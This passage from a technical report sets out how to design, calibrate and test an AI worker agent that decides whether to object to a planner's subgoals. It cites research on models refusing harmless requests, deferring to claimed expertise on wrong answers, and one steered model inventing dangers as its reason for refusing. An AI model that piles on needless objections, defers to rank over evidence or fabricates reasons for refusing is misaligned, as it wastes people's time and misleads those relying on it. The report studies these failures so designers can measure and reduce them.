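| Search first | 72% | 4% | 62 |

Telling the worker to search first helps it catch more flaws without adding needless objections, so the instruction is worth keeping however harmful the errors are, unless the searches take too long.

The instruction to object when in doubt makes the worker less discriminating, but it could still be worth using if nothing better is available. In a workflow of 20 subgoals with one flaw, it would catch 0.15 more flaws on average and add 1.52 needless objections, which take 0.76 hours. It therefore saves time only if a missed flaw wastes more than about 5 hours. The designer has to calculate this using the real base rate of flaws, because simply counting errors on contrast pairs would understate the time lost to needless objections.

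Running the current prompt twice also helps, because it shows how much the results vary by chance. With 20 pairs, searching first would add two or three catches, which a second run of the current prompt might also do by luck. If the designer tries many wordings, the final comparison should use pairs that weren't used to choose between them, since the best of 20 useless instructions will usually look a little better than the current prompt.

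The same test applies to any other change of wording, including telling the worker it is a senior engineer. The designer should remove any instruction that fails, even if it sounds sensible. The designer should also rerun the pairs after retraining or replacing the model, because an instruction that helped the old worker may have no effect on the new one, or the opposite effect, as happened with DeepSeek-V2.

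## Conditioning on seniority

Telling a worker in its prompt that it is a senior engineer helps only if the model already connects that phrase with good judgment. A designer can instead train the model to make this connection by labelling each record with the seniority of the expert who responded. When the worker is in use, the designer attaches the label "senior" to every subgoal it receives. The worker should then respond as the senior experts did, rather than as a blend of all the experts in the records.

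Conditioning on seniority makes sense if senior experts object more often than juniors, or choose their objections better. The label must also reflect how seniors judge requests, not just which requests they receive.

### Whose seniority?

"Seniority" can describe the expert whom the worker imitates, the person who receives its objection, or the author of the work under discussion. In the database clean-up, for example, these could be a veteran database administrator whose records the worker learned from, a newly hired product manager who is planning the clean-up, and a principal engineer who wrote the billing query that still reads the old column.

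An expert's own seniority may affect how readily they object. The seniority of the person receiving the objection can make people hold back, as junior hospital staff often do with their supervisors. The seniority of the work's author can affect how good the work looks. In code review, the author usually receives the comments, so it is hard to tell whether a reviewer who goes easy on a principal engineer trusts the code or fears the engineer.

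The seniority label in the training data should describe only the responding expert. If "senior" refers to the expert in some records and to the planner in others, the worker will learn an unintended mixture of the two.

### How the label works

In the earlier case of 50 records that looked alike to the model, experts objected in 15, so the worker learned to object with a probability of 30%. Now suppose that seniors handled 20 of those records and objected in 12, while juniors handled 30 and objected in 3. With labels, the model can use a separate probability for each group, and the quantity that training tries to maximise becomes

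12 log p_senior + 8 log(1 − p_senior) + 3 log p_junior + 27 log(1 − p_junior).

This is highest at p_senior = 60% and p_junior = 10%. Setting the label to "senior" therefore doubles the worker's objection rate on such subgoals, and the designer can switch back without retraining.

The label doesn't bring in an outcome reward, because the expert's rank is fixed before they respond.

One drawback is that the "senior" label picks up everything else that distinguishes seniors, including how they write and what they know. If seniors often objected because of things the records leave out, such as an old billing outage, the label will also make the worker object more often without evidence.

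### Do senior experts object more?

Some of the best data come from academic peer review, where conference organizers know the seniority of thousands of reviewers. A low score shows how severe a reviewer is, though scoring a finished paper isn't the same as objecting to a subgoal. Academics often complain that junior reviewers are harsher, whereas the junior in the earlier examples was deferential.

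*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) looked for such a difference in 13,674 reviews for a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The study compared scores from senior researchers, junior researchers and PhD students using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). A d of 0.2 usually counts as small. The largest in the study was 0.07, for novelty, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

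If anything, the seniors scored slightly lower than the juniors. About 41% of novelty scores were below 3, the mark for an acceptable paper, and lowering scores by 0.07 standard deviations would raise that to about 44% if they were roughly bell-shaped. Seniority made more difference to reviewers' stated confidence (d = 0.36 between senior researchers and students). So a "senior" label might make a worker sound more confident without making it object much more.

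The comparison is fairly well controlled because seniors and juniors reviewed much the same papers. The organisers planned to give each paper to three invited reviewers, mostly senior researchers, and three volunteers, mostly students. But nobody knew which papers were flawed, so the scores can't show whose judgment was better.

Results were similar at a later conference, ICML 2020. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes adding 52 novices, nearly all students or recent graduates, to the conference's 3,012 reviewers. On a 6-point scale, the novices' first scores averaged 3.34 and everyone else's 3.25, a difference that could easily be chance. Within the main pool, reviewers invited by the organisers were more senior on average than those who had nominated themselves, and they gave slightly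 lower scores, averaging 3.21 against 3.35. With over 15,000 reviews, this difference was clearly not chance.

Senior committee members, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, also rated the novices' reviews higher than the others, at 2.26 against 2.08 out of 3. But Stelmakh and colleagues had picked these novices from 134 candidates for the quality of a trial review, offered them mentoring, and given them fewer papers each. A designer could similarly judge a sample of each expert's objections instead of relying on job titles, which would have excluded these reviewers.

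The trial reviews were also a randomised experiment, which Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) report in *Prior and Prejudice*. Candidates who read beforehand that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected elsewhere scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than candidates who read no such note (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). No seniors took part, so the experiment can't show whether novices are harsher than seniors. It does suggest that a note about a request's history can make an expert judge the request more harshly, regardless of its content. A worker that imitates such experts may object to a ticket simply because someone rejected an earlier version.

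None of this supports the idea that seniors generally object much more. Juniors do seem to hold back in hospitals and cockpits, but there they have to challenge a superior in person, whereas conference reviewers score papers anonymously. After scoring, the NIPS reviewers of each paper discussed it under their own names, and the students posted very slightly less than the others (d = 0.07), possibly because they had less to say. Still, it seems worth recording whether the planner outranked the expert, since this may explain more of the variation in objections than the expert's own rank does.

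### Seniority of the author

A code author's rank affects how reviewers see the work, but perhaps not how much they say about it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. Each piece had a named fictional author, randomly described as either a Level 1 engineer or a much more senior principal engineer.

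Engineers rated code as 0.15 standard deviations less effective when it seemed to come from a junior, and rated the junior author as 0.18 standard deviations less competent. The number of comments they left didn't change. Comments are the study's closest measure of objections, so there is no sign that reviewers objected more when the author seemed junior. The result was the same before and after the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review, partway through the study.

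Field data look different. Butler and colleagues cite a study of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which junior engineers' odds of meeting strong pushback were about 2.6 times those of senior engineers on comparable changes. Juniors may write worse code in ways the study couldn't adjust for, or reviewers may be harder on them. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias could explain about a third of the gap, but warn that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is also based on their ratings of competence rather than on the comments, and only the ratings changed.

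If the records show job titles and juniors received more pushback, for almost any reason, a worker trained on such reviews can learn to object more to a junior's request than to an identical request from a senior.

### Training on experienced reviewers' comments

Instead of labelling experts, a designer can give the experienced ones more weight in training. Lin and colleagues, whose work on code review came up earlier, tested this by multiplying the training loss for each comment by

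weight = e^(1 + share),

where the share is the proportion of a project's past changes that the reviewer wrote, or of its past reviews in which they took part. (Some versions combined the two, and some looked only at one part of the project.) Someone with a share of one half counts e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as a newcomer. No comment can count more than e, or about 2.7, times as much as another.

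The original model wrote applicable comments on 42 of 100 test changes, and the best weighted version did so on 54, an increase of 29%. Lin and colleagues also report that weighting helped the model find up to 129% more functional issues, which are faults that could make the program fail. These are the best results from 12 weighted versions, which wrote between 37 and 54 applicable comments, so some of the improvement is probably luck. But 11 of the 12 did better than the original, which would be surprising if the weighting did nothing. A cruder method, which showed the model each comment from an experienced reviewer several times, produced 38 to 44 applicable comments.

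These figures measure what the comments contained, not how often the model objected. As with CodeReviewer's comment-writing file, every training example included a comment, so the model commented on every change with or without the weighting. Lin and colleagues treat deciding whether a change needs a comment as a separate task, which they didn't train the model to do. Their method might make a worker's objections more useful, but their results don't show how it would affect the hit rate or the needless-objection rate.

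Their measure of experience is also quite different from a job title. A junior who wrote most of the billing service would count as very experienced there, and a newly hired director as a newcomer. Familiarity with the system is probably better to record in a worker's training labels than job title, since it is closer to what helps an expert spot a flaw.

### When "senior" means "hard case"

Seniors in a company's records may object far more often than juniors without being any stricter, because managers tend to give risky or unclear requests to their most experienced people. Suppose both groups object to 80% of flawed requests, but 35% of the seniors' requests are flawed compared with 8% of the juniors'. Seniors could then object to 30% of all their requests and juniors to only 10%.

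| Per 1,000 cases | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed requests | 350 | 80 |
| Objections to flawed requests | 280 | 64 |
| Sound requests | 650 | 920 |
| Objections to sound requests | 20 | 36 |
| Total objections | 300 | 100 |

The needless-objection rate is 20/650, or about 3%, for seniors and 36/920, or about 4%, for juniors. The two groups judge requests almost identically, and nearly all of the threefold difference comes from the requests they receive. A worker trained with these labels will mostly learn that "senior" means a request is more likely to be flawed.

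Like any wrong base rate, this error does the most harm when the text leaves it unclear whether a request is flawed. The odds that a request is flawed are 0.54 (0.35/0.65) for seniors and 0.087 (0.08/0.92) for juniors, about a sixfold difference. If flawed requests look the same in both groups, and so do sound ones, a vaguely suspicious request with a 10% chance of being flawed when a junior receives it would have a 41% chance when a senior does.

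At worst, the text doesn't help the worker tell flawed subgoals from sound ones, and it objects at the rate that goes with its label. In a workflow where 8% of subgoals are flawed, a worker labelled "junior" would then catch 8 flaws in every 1,000 subgoals and make 92 needless objections. Labelled "senior", it would catch 24 and make 276. Its needless-objection rate would be 30%, about ten times that of the seniors it is supposed to imitate. Each extra flaw caught would come with 11.5 extra needless objections, which would take nearly six hours of the planner's time at half an hour each.

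### Matching cases or labelling the standard

To find out whether seniors judge differently, the designer has to compare them with juniors on similar cases. If judges have already labelled the requests as flawed or sound, reweighting the seniors' records is enough. The designer weights each of the seniors' flawed requests by 0.08/0.35, or 0.23, and each sound one by 0.92/0.65, or 1.42, so that the seniors have the same mix as the juniors. The seniors' objection rate then falls from 30% to 9.2%, slightly below the juniors' 10%. Training on the reweighted records removes most of the misleading link between the seniority label and objecting, though the seniors' flawed requests may still differ in kind from the juniors'.

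Without the judges' labels, the designer can match requests on facts known before the expert replied, such as the system involved, whether the change was reversible, and who had asked for it. Matching on these facts leaves out whatever else made a manager think a request needed a senior, so it will probably correct only part of the problem. Some requests won't have a match, for instance if juniors never handle deletions in production. The best records come from teams where a queue sends each request to whoever is free, because seniors and juniors then receive much the same mix by chance.

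In many workplaces, a better remedy is to label the standard the expert was applying rather than the expert's rank. For example, a team might raise any reasonable doubt about a change to live payments but only serious problems with a prototype. Labels such as "raise any reasonable doubt" and "raise serious problems only" describe what the designer wants to control, and a planner can understand them too.

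If nobody wrote the standards down, judged records can help to recover them. An expert with a hit rate of 80% and a needless-objection rate of 10% is probably applying a stricter standard than one with 60% and 2%. An expert with 80% and 2% has better judgment than either, and the designer may want more records from that person whatever the label. (Estimating these rates for each expert takes a lot of judged cases, so grouping experts by team is often more realistic.)

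A record's label mustn't depend on what the expert did in that record. If the designer marks every record with an objection as "strict" and every other record as "lenient", the label alone predicts whether the expert objected, and the worker will learn to object to everything under "strict" and nothing under "lenient". The designer should set the label from the policy in force at the time, or from the same expert's other cases.

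Labelling the standard also doesn't remove the need for matching. A payments team may both be stricter and receive more bad requests, in which case the label "strict" would still partly indicate that a request is probably flawed.

### Do models defer to rank?

The planner's seniority can affect how often the worker objects even if the training labels don't mention it, because the model may already defer to titles. Researchers usually test for such deference by attaching a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and counting how often the model adopts it. They disagree about whether the source's supposed expertise affects that rate.

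In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that are small by current standards (7–8 billion parameters). When a user said they believed a wrong answer, the models agreed 64% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or, say, a professor changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%. The researchers also examined the internals of two of the models, which represented users with different levels of expertise in much the same way.

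In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested three models of similar size on medical exam questions, adding a hint that a person of a certain medical rank favoured a particular wrong answer. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

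In the 2025 study, users described their own expertise and gave their opinion before the question. In the 2026 study, the opinion was someone else's and came after the question, and the ranks came from the same field as the question. Of these differences, Joswin and colleagues emphasise the order. They argue that a hint placed first affects how the model starts processing the question, whereas a later hint has to override an answer already forming.

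In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026), moving an expert's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. But this effect of order doesn't explain why one experiment found a difference between ranks and the other didn't. The type of rank may be a better explanation, since a physician is more likely than a first-year student to know the answer to a medical question. Or models may agree so readily with users' own opinions that rank adds little. Wang and colleagues found less agreement when the opinion belonged to other people, which would leave more room for rank to matter.

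Nguyen and colleagues also measured which words in the prompt pushed the models towards the wrong answer. The claim itself contributed more than the expert's credentials, which fits the 2025 result. However, all their fictional experts were impressive, so the experiment couldn't show whether a less impressive source would be less persuasive.

The closest match to a planner who insists on a subgoal comes from *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistently they answered it. They then let the model answer again and suggested a different, wrong answer. Depending on the subject, GPT-5.4 switched to the wrong answer on 6–17% of questions where its earlier answers had all agreed, and on 16–30% of the others. Guo and colleagues report that models switched more often the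 more expert the user seemed, whether or not the models were certain.

The suggestions in all these experiments were wrong, so any deference counted as a mistake. At work, an expert planner is usually right, and a worker that ignored expertise would raise more needless objections. The weight a worker should give the planner's rank depends on how well rank predicts flawed instructions in that workplace.

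### What to tell the worker about the planner

The safest default is to leave the planner's job title out of the prompt when the worker estimates whether a subgoal is flawed. The designer should also remove titles and email signatures from the training records. Otherwise the worker can learn from its experts to judge directors' subgoals more leniently, and will do so whenever a title appears in a subgoal.

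If some planners make fewer mistakes, the designer can account for that in code, using the base-rate correction described earlier. Say the worker's estimates assume that 10% of subgoals are flawed, but an audit finds only 4% for one experienced planner. The designer should then multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.042/0.111, or 0.375. If the worker estimates a 15% chance that another service still needs a column, the correction lowers it to about 6%. That is still above the 5% threshold for running an irreversible deletion, so the worker should object even to this planner. If the designer instead mentions to the worker that the planner is a director, the designer can't control the size of the adjustment, which could easily be large enough to stop the worker from objecting.

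Specific knowledge is more useful than rank. "The planner maintains the billing service" is a reason to think they know which columns the service reads, and the worker can check the claim against the service's list of owners. It is still better to state facts about the system than to praise the planner. If the planner has confirmed that no other service uses the column, the prompt should give the date and method of that check so that the worker can look for code added since.

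The worker may also need to know who can approve a risky step, but having that authority doesn't make someone right. A director may be entitled to delete the column and still be mistaken about the billing service. If the worker gives a probability in response to one prompt and writes its objection in response to a later one, the planner's role can be left out until the later prompt. Knowing the role can then help the worker decide how much to explain and where to send the objection, without affecting whether it objects.

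A designer can check for deference by giving the worker the same subgoals under different titles, such as "intern" and "vice-president", and comparing its risk estimates. Guo and colleagues' results suggest including many subgoals the worker is unsure about, because models deferred more often on those. The designer can also add a second message in which the planner insists without giving new evidence. The worker can then carry out the subgoal if the planner has the authority to order it, but its risk estimate shouldn't change.

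## Training a separate decision to object and setting its threshold

A decision marker is a word or symbol at the start of the worker's reply that shows whether an objection or the finished work will follow. The worker writes this marker as part of its reply, whereas a designer attaches a seniority label before the worker replies. The decision to object then depends only on the probability of the objection marker, which ordinary code can read and compare with a threshold.

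### How a decision marker works

1. The designer puts an "object" marker at the start of every training reply in which the expert objected, and a "proceed" marker at the start of every other reply.
2. The worker learns to imitate the marked replies.
3. In use, the worker reads a subgoal, and code reads the probability it gives to the "object" marker.
4. If that probability reaches the threshold, code inserts the "object" marker and the worker writes its objection. Otherwise, code inserts "proceed" and the worker carries out the subgoal.

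The training score for each record now has two parts:

log P(marker | subgoal) + log P(rest of the reply | marker, subgoal).

The first part is the same calculation as in the earlier case, where experts objected in 15 of 50 similar records and the worker learned a 30% probability of objecting. Without markers, that 30% would be spread over many possible openings, such as "Before I delete this" and "The billing service still", and the designer would have to find them all and add up their probabilities.

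Because the worker is learning to predict the marker, the marker has to depend on what the expert did in that record, whereas a seniority label must not.

The marker should also come after the evidence, so where an expert searched the billing code before replying, the designer should put the marker after the search. If the worker produces the marker before opening the code, the marker's probability reflects only how the request is worded.

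The same worker can then serve a payments team with a threshold of 5% and a prototype team with a threshold of 20% without retraining. It gets no reward for how either team's project turns out.

### Results for refusals

Jain and colleagues developed this method for refusals in *Refusal Tokens*, first posted in December 2024. They trained Llama-3 8B, a small open model, to begin each reply with a marker indicating whether it would refuse or respond. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not how well a worker would spot flawed subgoals.

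They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were warranted) with the equivalent of a hit rate (the share of requests deserving a refusal that got one):

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Training with markers raised F1 (a perfect model scores 1) from 0.918 to 0.940 before anyone changed a threshold. With a separate marker for each category of refusal, lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and left wrongful refusals almost unchanged. Applying the same threshold to a single general marker raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%. Lowering the threshold only for the kinds of refusal that a model makes too rarely therefore seems safer.

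F1 doesn't account for how much harm each error does, so it isn't a good target for a worker. In the earlier comparison, worker A has an F1 of about 0.43 and worker B about 0.61, but A wastes less of the planner's time when a missed flaw wastes 10 hours.

The model was also much less likely to refuse harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, tested the version with category markers on several benchmarks. On CoCoNot, which uses the same five categories as the markers, it refused 94% of the prompts that deserved refusal and 12% of the harmless prompts that resemble them. It refused only 59% of the harmful prompts in another benchmark, WildGuard, and 20.5% of those in a third, which disguises its harmful requests. So a threshold that suits one source of requests can be badly wrong for another.

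A special marker may not be necessary. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation, using only the probabilities that a model gave to the possible first words or word fragments of its reply. A simple classifier was right more than 99% of the time for three small models, and 97–98% of the time for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reveal only their 20 most likely options.

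Those categories were easy to tell apart, though, and most of the ordinary chats that ended up closest to the refusals were missing something, such as the sentence the user wanted translated. A response's first words therefore tend not to distinguish refusals from requests for information. Explicit markers can keep objections, questions and refusals separate, provided the training records also separate them.

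### How decoding changes the objection rate

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into a reply. Suppose the "object" marker has a probability of 30% on each of 100 subgoals. The worker objects to about 30 of them if the system samples from the probabilities, but to none if it always takes the most likely marker.

Many systems fall in between because they use a sampling temperature T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the 30% is unchanged. At 0.7 it falls to 23%, at 0.5 it falls to 16%, and at 2 it rises to 40%. Some systems also discard unlikely options before sampling. If a system keeps only the most likely options that together reach 90%, a marker with a probability of 8% never appears, because "proceed" already has 92%.

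An imitation-trained worker matches its experts' objection rate only if it samples at a temperature of 1 without discarding any possible outputs. If a worker objects far less often than its experts did, the designer should check the decoding settings before looking for a problem in the training.

Matching the experts' rate by random sampling is also wasteful. Suppose that 10 subgoals each have a 70% chance of being flawed, another 90 each have a 10% chance, and the marker's probabilities match. On average, there are 16 flaws, and random sampling produces 16 objections, about 6 of them needed. Always taking the most likely marker produces 10 objections, 7 of them needed. Sampling catches fewer flaws and makes over three times as many needless objections, because more than half of its objections fall on the safer group.

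Random sampling also lets the planner get rid of an objection by resubmitting the subgoal. At a probability of 30%, the worker would go ahead on the first or second try 91% of the time. A fixed threshold gives the same answer each time, as long as the subgoal and its context stay the same. (With two markers, always taking the likeliest one amounts to a threshold of 50%, far above the 5% that suits a risky deletion.)

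### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

To set the threshold, judges label a sample of subgoals from the new workflow, and the worker reads each one and stops at the marker. The designer can then try any number of thresholds on the saved probabilities. Kainan and Zychlinski say this takes little compute because the model never writes the full replies.

Suppose the judges label 400 subgoals and find 20 flawed. As before, a needless objection wastes half an hour.

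| Marker threshold | Flaws caught (of 20) | Needless objections (of 380) | Hours lost if a missed flaw costs 10 | Hours lost if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 2 | 131 | 27 |
| 10% | 12 | 8 | 84 | 20 |
| 4% | 15 | 23 | 61.5 | 21.5 |
| 2% | 17 | 57 | 58.5 | 34.5 |
| 1% | 18 | 133 | 86.5 | 70.5 |

The best marker threshold is 2% if a missed flaw wastes 10 hours and 10% if it wastes 2 hours. The cost formula gives thresholds of 5% and 20% for the probability of a flaw, so in this example the marker's probabilities are too low to use with the formula directly. Choosing the threshold from the table avoids this problem and also accounts for the new workflow's base rate without a separate correction.

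The formula still helps explain the choice. Lowering the threshold from 4% to 2% adds 36 objections, of which two are needed. That is about 5.6%, just over the 5% that makes an objection worthwhile at 10 hours. Lowering it from 2% to 1% adds 77 objections, of which only one is needed.

With only 20 flawed cases, the designer shouldn't trust small differences between thresholds. If each missed flaw counts as 10 hours lost, the 2% threshold saves three hours compared with the 4% one, which is less than the time lost to a single miss. Judges could add flawed cases from the old records, weighted to match the new base rate, if the flaws are of the same kind.

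Alagharu and colleagues set a threshold in their method using Youden's J, which in this report's terms is the hit rate minus the needless-objection rate. In the table, J is highest at a threshold of 2%, regardless of how many hours a missed flaw wastes. When 5% of subgoals are flawed, using J is equivalent to treating a missed flaw as 19 times as bad as a needless objection. The 2% threshold works well if a missed flaw wastes 10 hours, but if a missed flaw wastes 2 hours, this threshold wastes 14.5 more hours than a threshold of 10%.

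A threshold usually produces about the same rate on new cases from the same source. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes setting one on half of a test set so that a model would abstain at a chosen rate. The rate on the other half missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. The test measured only how often the model abstained, not whether it abstained on the right questions.

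Confidence estimates corrected on one set of questions can be unreliable on another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had 12 versions of small open models answer a factual question only if their estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold. Moon first corrected each model's estimates using labelled answers. When those answers came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the models were tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, they did worse at a threshold of 75% than if they had never answered. When the two sets were swapped, the models were merely cautious.

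Moon also tested how many labels one of these models needed. At the 75% threshold, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and an abstention earned nothing. With the raw estimates, the model averaged −0.887 points per question. Correcting them with 100 labelled questions raised the average to −0.042, still worse than never answering. The average was +0.023 with 200 labels and only +0.036 with 2,540. A few hundred labels may be enough for a worker too, though most of them will be for sound subgoals if flaws are rare.

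### Predicting the experts or predicting the flaw

As with any worker trained by plain imitation, the marker's probability is that of an objection, not of a flaw.

On the earlier reporting team, experts objected to 12% of flawed requests and 0.5% of sound ones. If a subgoal has a probability q of being flawed, a worker that imitates them perfectly gives the "object" marker a probability of

0.12q + 0.005(1 − q).

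Even when a subgoal is certainly flawed, the probability of the objection marker is only 12%, so a worker that always picks the most likely marker would never object. But the probability still rises with q, the chance of a flaw, from about 1.1% when q is 5% to 2.8% when q is 20%. The designer can in principle undo the experts' reluctance to object by setting the marker threshold at 1.1% or 2.8%, without rewriting any records.

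In practice, the worker would have to distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 1.1% using records that contain very few objections. The experts must also have been fairly evenly reluctant to object across different kinds of flaw. If they kept quiet about some kinds almost every time, as the airline crews did about omitted verifications, the marker's probability will be close to zero for those flaws and no sensible threshold will catch them. In that case, the designer has to put the judges' labels into the training data, so that the marker shows whether the subgoal was flawed.

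Even then, the probabilities may be too extreme, and temperature scaling is a common remedy. The designer divides the marker's log-odds by a number T, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit a labelled sample as well as possible. Suppose the worker gives subgoals a 95% chance of being flawed when only 80% are. The log-odds need to fall from 2.94 to 1.39, so T is about 2.1, and an estimate of 99% becomes about 90%. (The formula is the same as for a sampling temperature, but here it corrects an estimate instead of adjusting random choices.)

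Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a worker whose estimates are all too low because its experts kept quiet. The designer has to correct that by fitting a second number and adding it to the log-odds. Neither correction changes the order of the subgoals if T is positive, so a designer who picks the threshold from a labelled table gains nothing from them. They are useful when costs change often and the designer wants to apply the formula without making a new table.

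Moon's results suggest that later training can make this correction more necessary. On multiple-choice questions, the models' overconfidence was on average 9.3 percentage points higher after training on people's preferences than after the earlier training on example replies, while their accuracy hardly changed. The models were about equally well calibrated at both stages once a temperature was fitted separately for each. The designer should therefore recheck a worker's marker probabilities if a developer trains it further after imitation.

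### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Moon stated the threshold in the prompt and let the models decide whether to abstain, but the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Applying the threshold in code to the corrected estimates had the intended effect, and the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

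Training a model to follow stated thresholds worked little better. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions each version answered at a threshold of 75% from 5% or less to over 90%. A marker's probability could be just as sensitive to wording, so the designer should recheck the threshold after editing the worker's prompt.

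Changing the rewards in training doesn't give much control either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to abstain, with three rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. With a threshold outside the model, one trained model could be set to answer any share of the questions.

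### Separate markers for different objections

Jain and colleagues' results with categories suggest giving a worker more than one "object" marker. One could be for harmful subgoals, such as deleting a column that the billing system still reads, another for impossible subgoals, and a third for cases where the worker sees a better alternative. If a missed objection wastes 10 hours, 2 hours and 1 hour respectively, the thresholds are 5%, 20% and 33%.

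Checking each marker against its own threshold can miss a subgoal with several smaller problems. Suppose a worker estimates a 3% chance of harm, a 10% chance that the task can't be done and a 20% chance that there is a better way. None of these reaches its threshold, but the expected loss from staying silent is 0.03 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.7 hours. The expected loss from a needless objection is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34 hours, so the worker should object. Code should therefore add up the expected losses, assuming the designer has corrected the probabilities to refer to flaws.

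Decoding can cause a similar mistake. If three "object" markers have a probability of 20% each and "proceed" has 40%, always choosing the most likely marker makes the worker proceed, even though objecting has a combined probability of 60%.

Using more markers also leaves fewer examples of each. The audit of 2,000 requests found 100 objections, so three markers would average about 33 examples each. A team with so few should probably start with one marker and split it later.

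With a low threshold, the worker writes objections it would rarely have written unprompted, and it may invent reasons for them. The text may also not match the marker, as Jain and colleagues report for refusals. The worker should check its reason, as described earlier, before sending the objection.

### Shifting a model's internal activations

Activation steering is another adjustable control. Like ACTOR, described earlier, it uses a "refusal direction" in a model's activations, but researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activations as the model runs instead of training the model. A larger multiple makes refusal more likely.

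Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations has side effects that are harder to control than those of a marker. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, such as safety concerns and incomplete requests. Adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by saying that information was missing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that different directions changed the stated reason, and it adds that the effect on refusal rates varied widely between model families.

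The reason a worker gives for objecting can also be nonsense. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) is a small study that turned up 250 internal features that Gemma-2-9B-IT associates with harmful requests. The model then refused 8 of 50 harmless questions, and told one user that learning Spanish was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Turning up random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. A worker steered towards objecting could make up technical reasons in the same way, and a planner would find those much harder to recognise as nonsense.

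*AlphaSteer* (2025) warns that adding a refusal direction to every input makes models refuse too many harmless prompts, and proposes leaving the activations for those prompts almost unchanged. Alagharu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless, then steered the model towards refusal for the harmful ones and away from it for the rest. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28% to 3.6%, while refusals of harmful prompts rose from 94.5% to 99%. Both rates improved because the classifier helped to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which steering harder can't do.

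### The limit of any threshold

A marker threshold has the same limit. If a flawed subgoal and a sound one have the same marker probability, the worker will object to both or to neither, wherever the designer sets the threshold. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% catches five more flaws and adds 49 needless objections. To catch those five flaws without the needless objections, the designer has to improve the marker probabilities.

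Zhang and colleagues measured how much better estimates can help. They had models withhold their least confident answers, at the same rate as the models trained to abstain. When confidence was simply the average probability of the words in the answer, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When the researchers instead sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed, 85% were, about the same as for the models trained to abstain. (The full method also rewards models for correct answers, which would be an outcome reward for a worker, but this comparison didn't use that stage.)

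A designer could try something similar by having the worker assess a subgoal several times, searching different files each time before it reaches the marker, and averaging the probabilities. The designer could also train a small classifier on the worker's activations, using judges' labels of which subgoals were flawed. The classifier would estimate flaws instead of the experts' behaviour, and the labels wouldn't depend on how the work turned out. Either method helps only if the worker has seen evidence of the flaw.

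## Testing the worker and adjusting it in use

The training records, prompt, labels and threshold affect one another, so a designer who has tuned each separately still doesn't know how often the finished worker will object. To find out, the designer needs to test the whole system on subgoals from the workflow it will join, with the prompt, tools and decoding settings that planners will use.

### Building the test

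The test should include contrast pairs made from the workflow's own tickets and code, none of which the worker saw in training. A worker that objects to both halves of a pair, or to neither, hasn't used the evidence.

Testing on pairs alone would overstate how often the worker will interrupt people. The sound subgoals in the pairs are designed to look suspicious, so a worker might object to 10% of them but only 2% of ordinary sound subgoals. The designer therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary subgoals, labelled by judges as in the audit.

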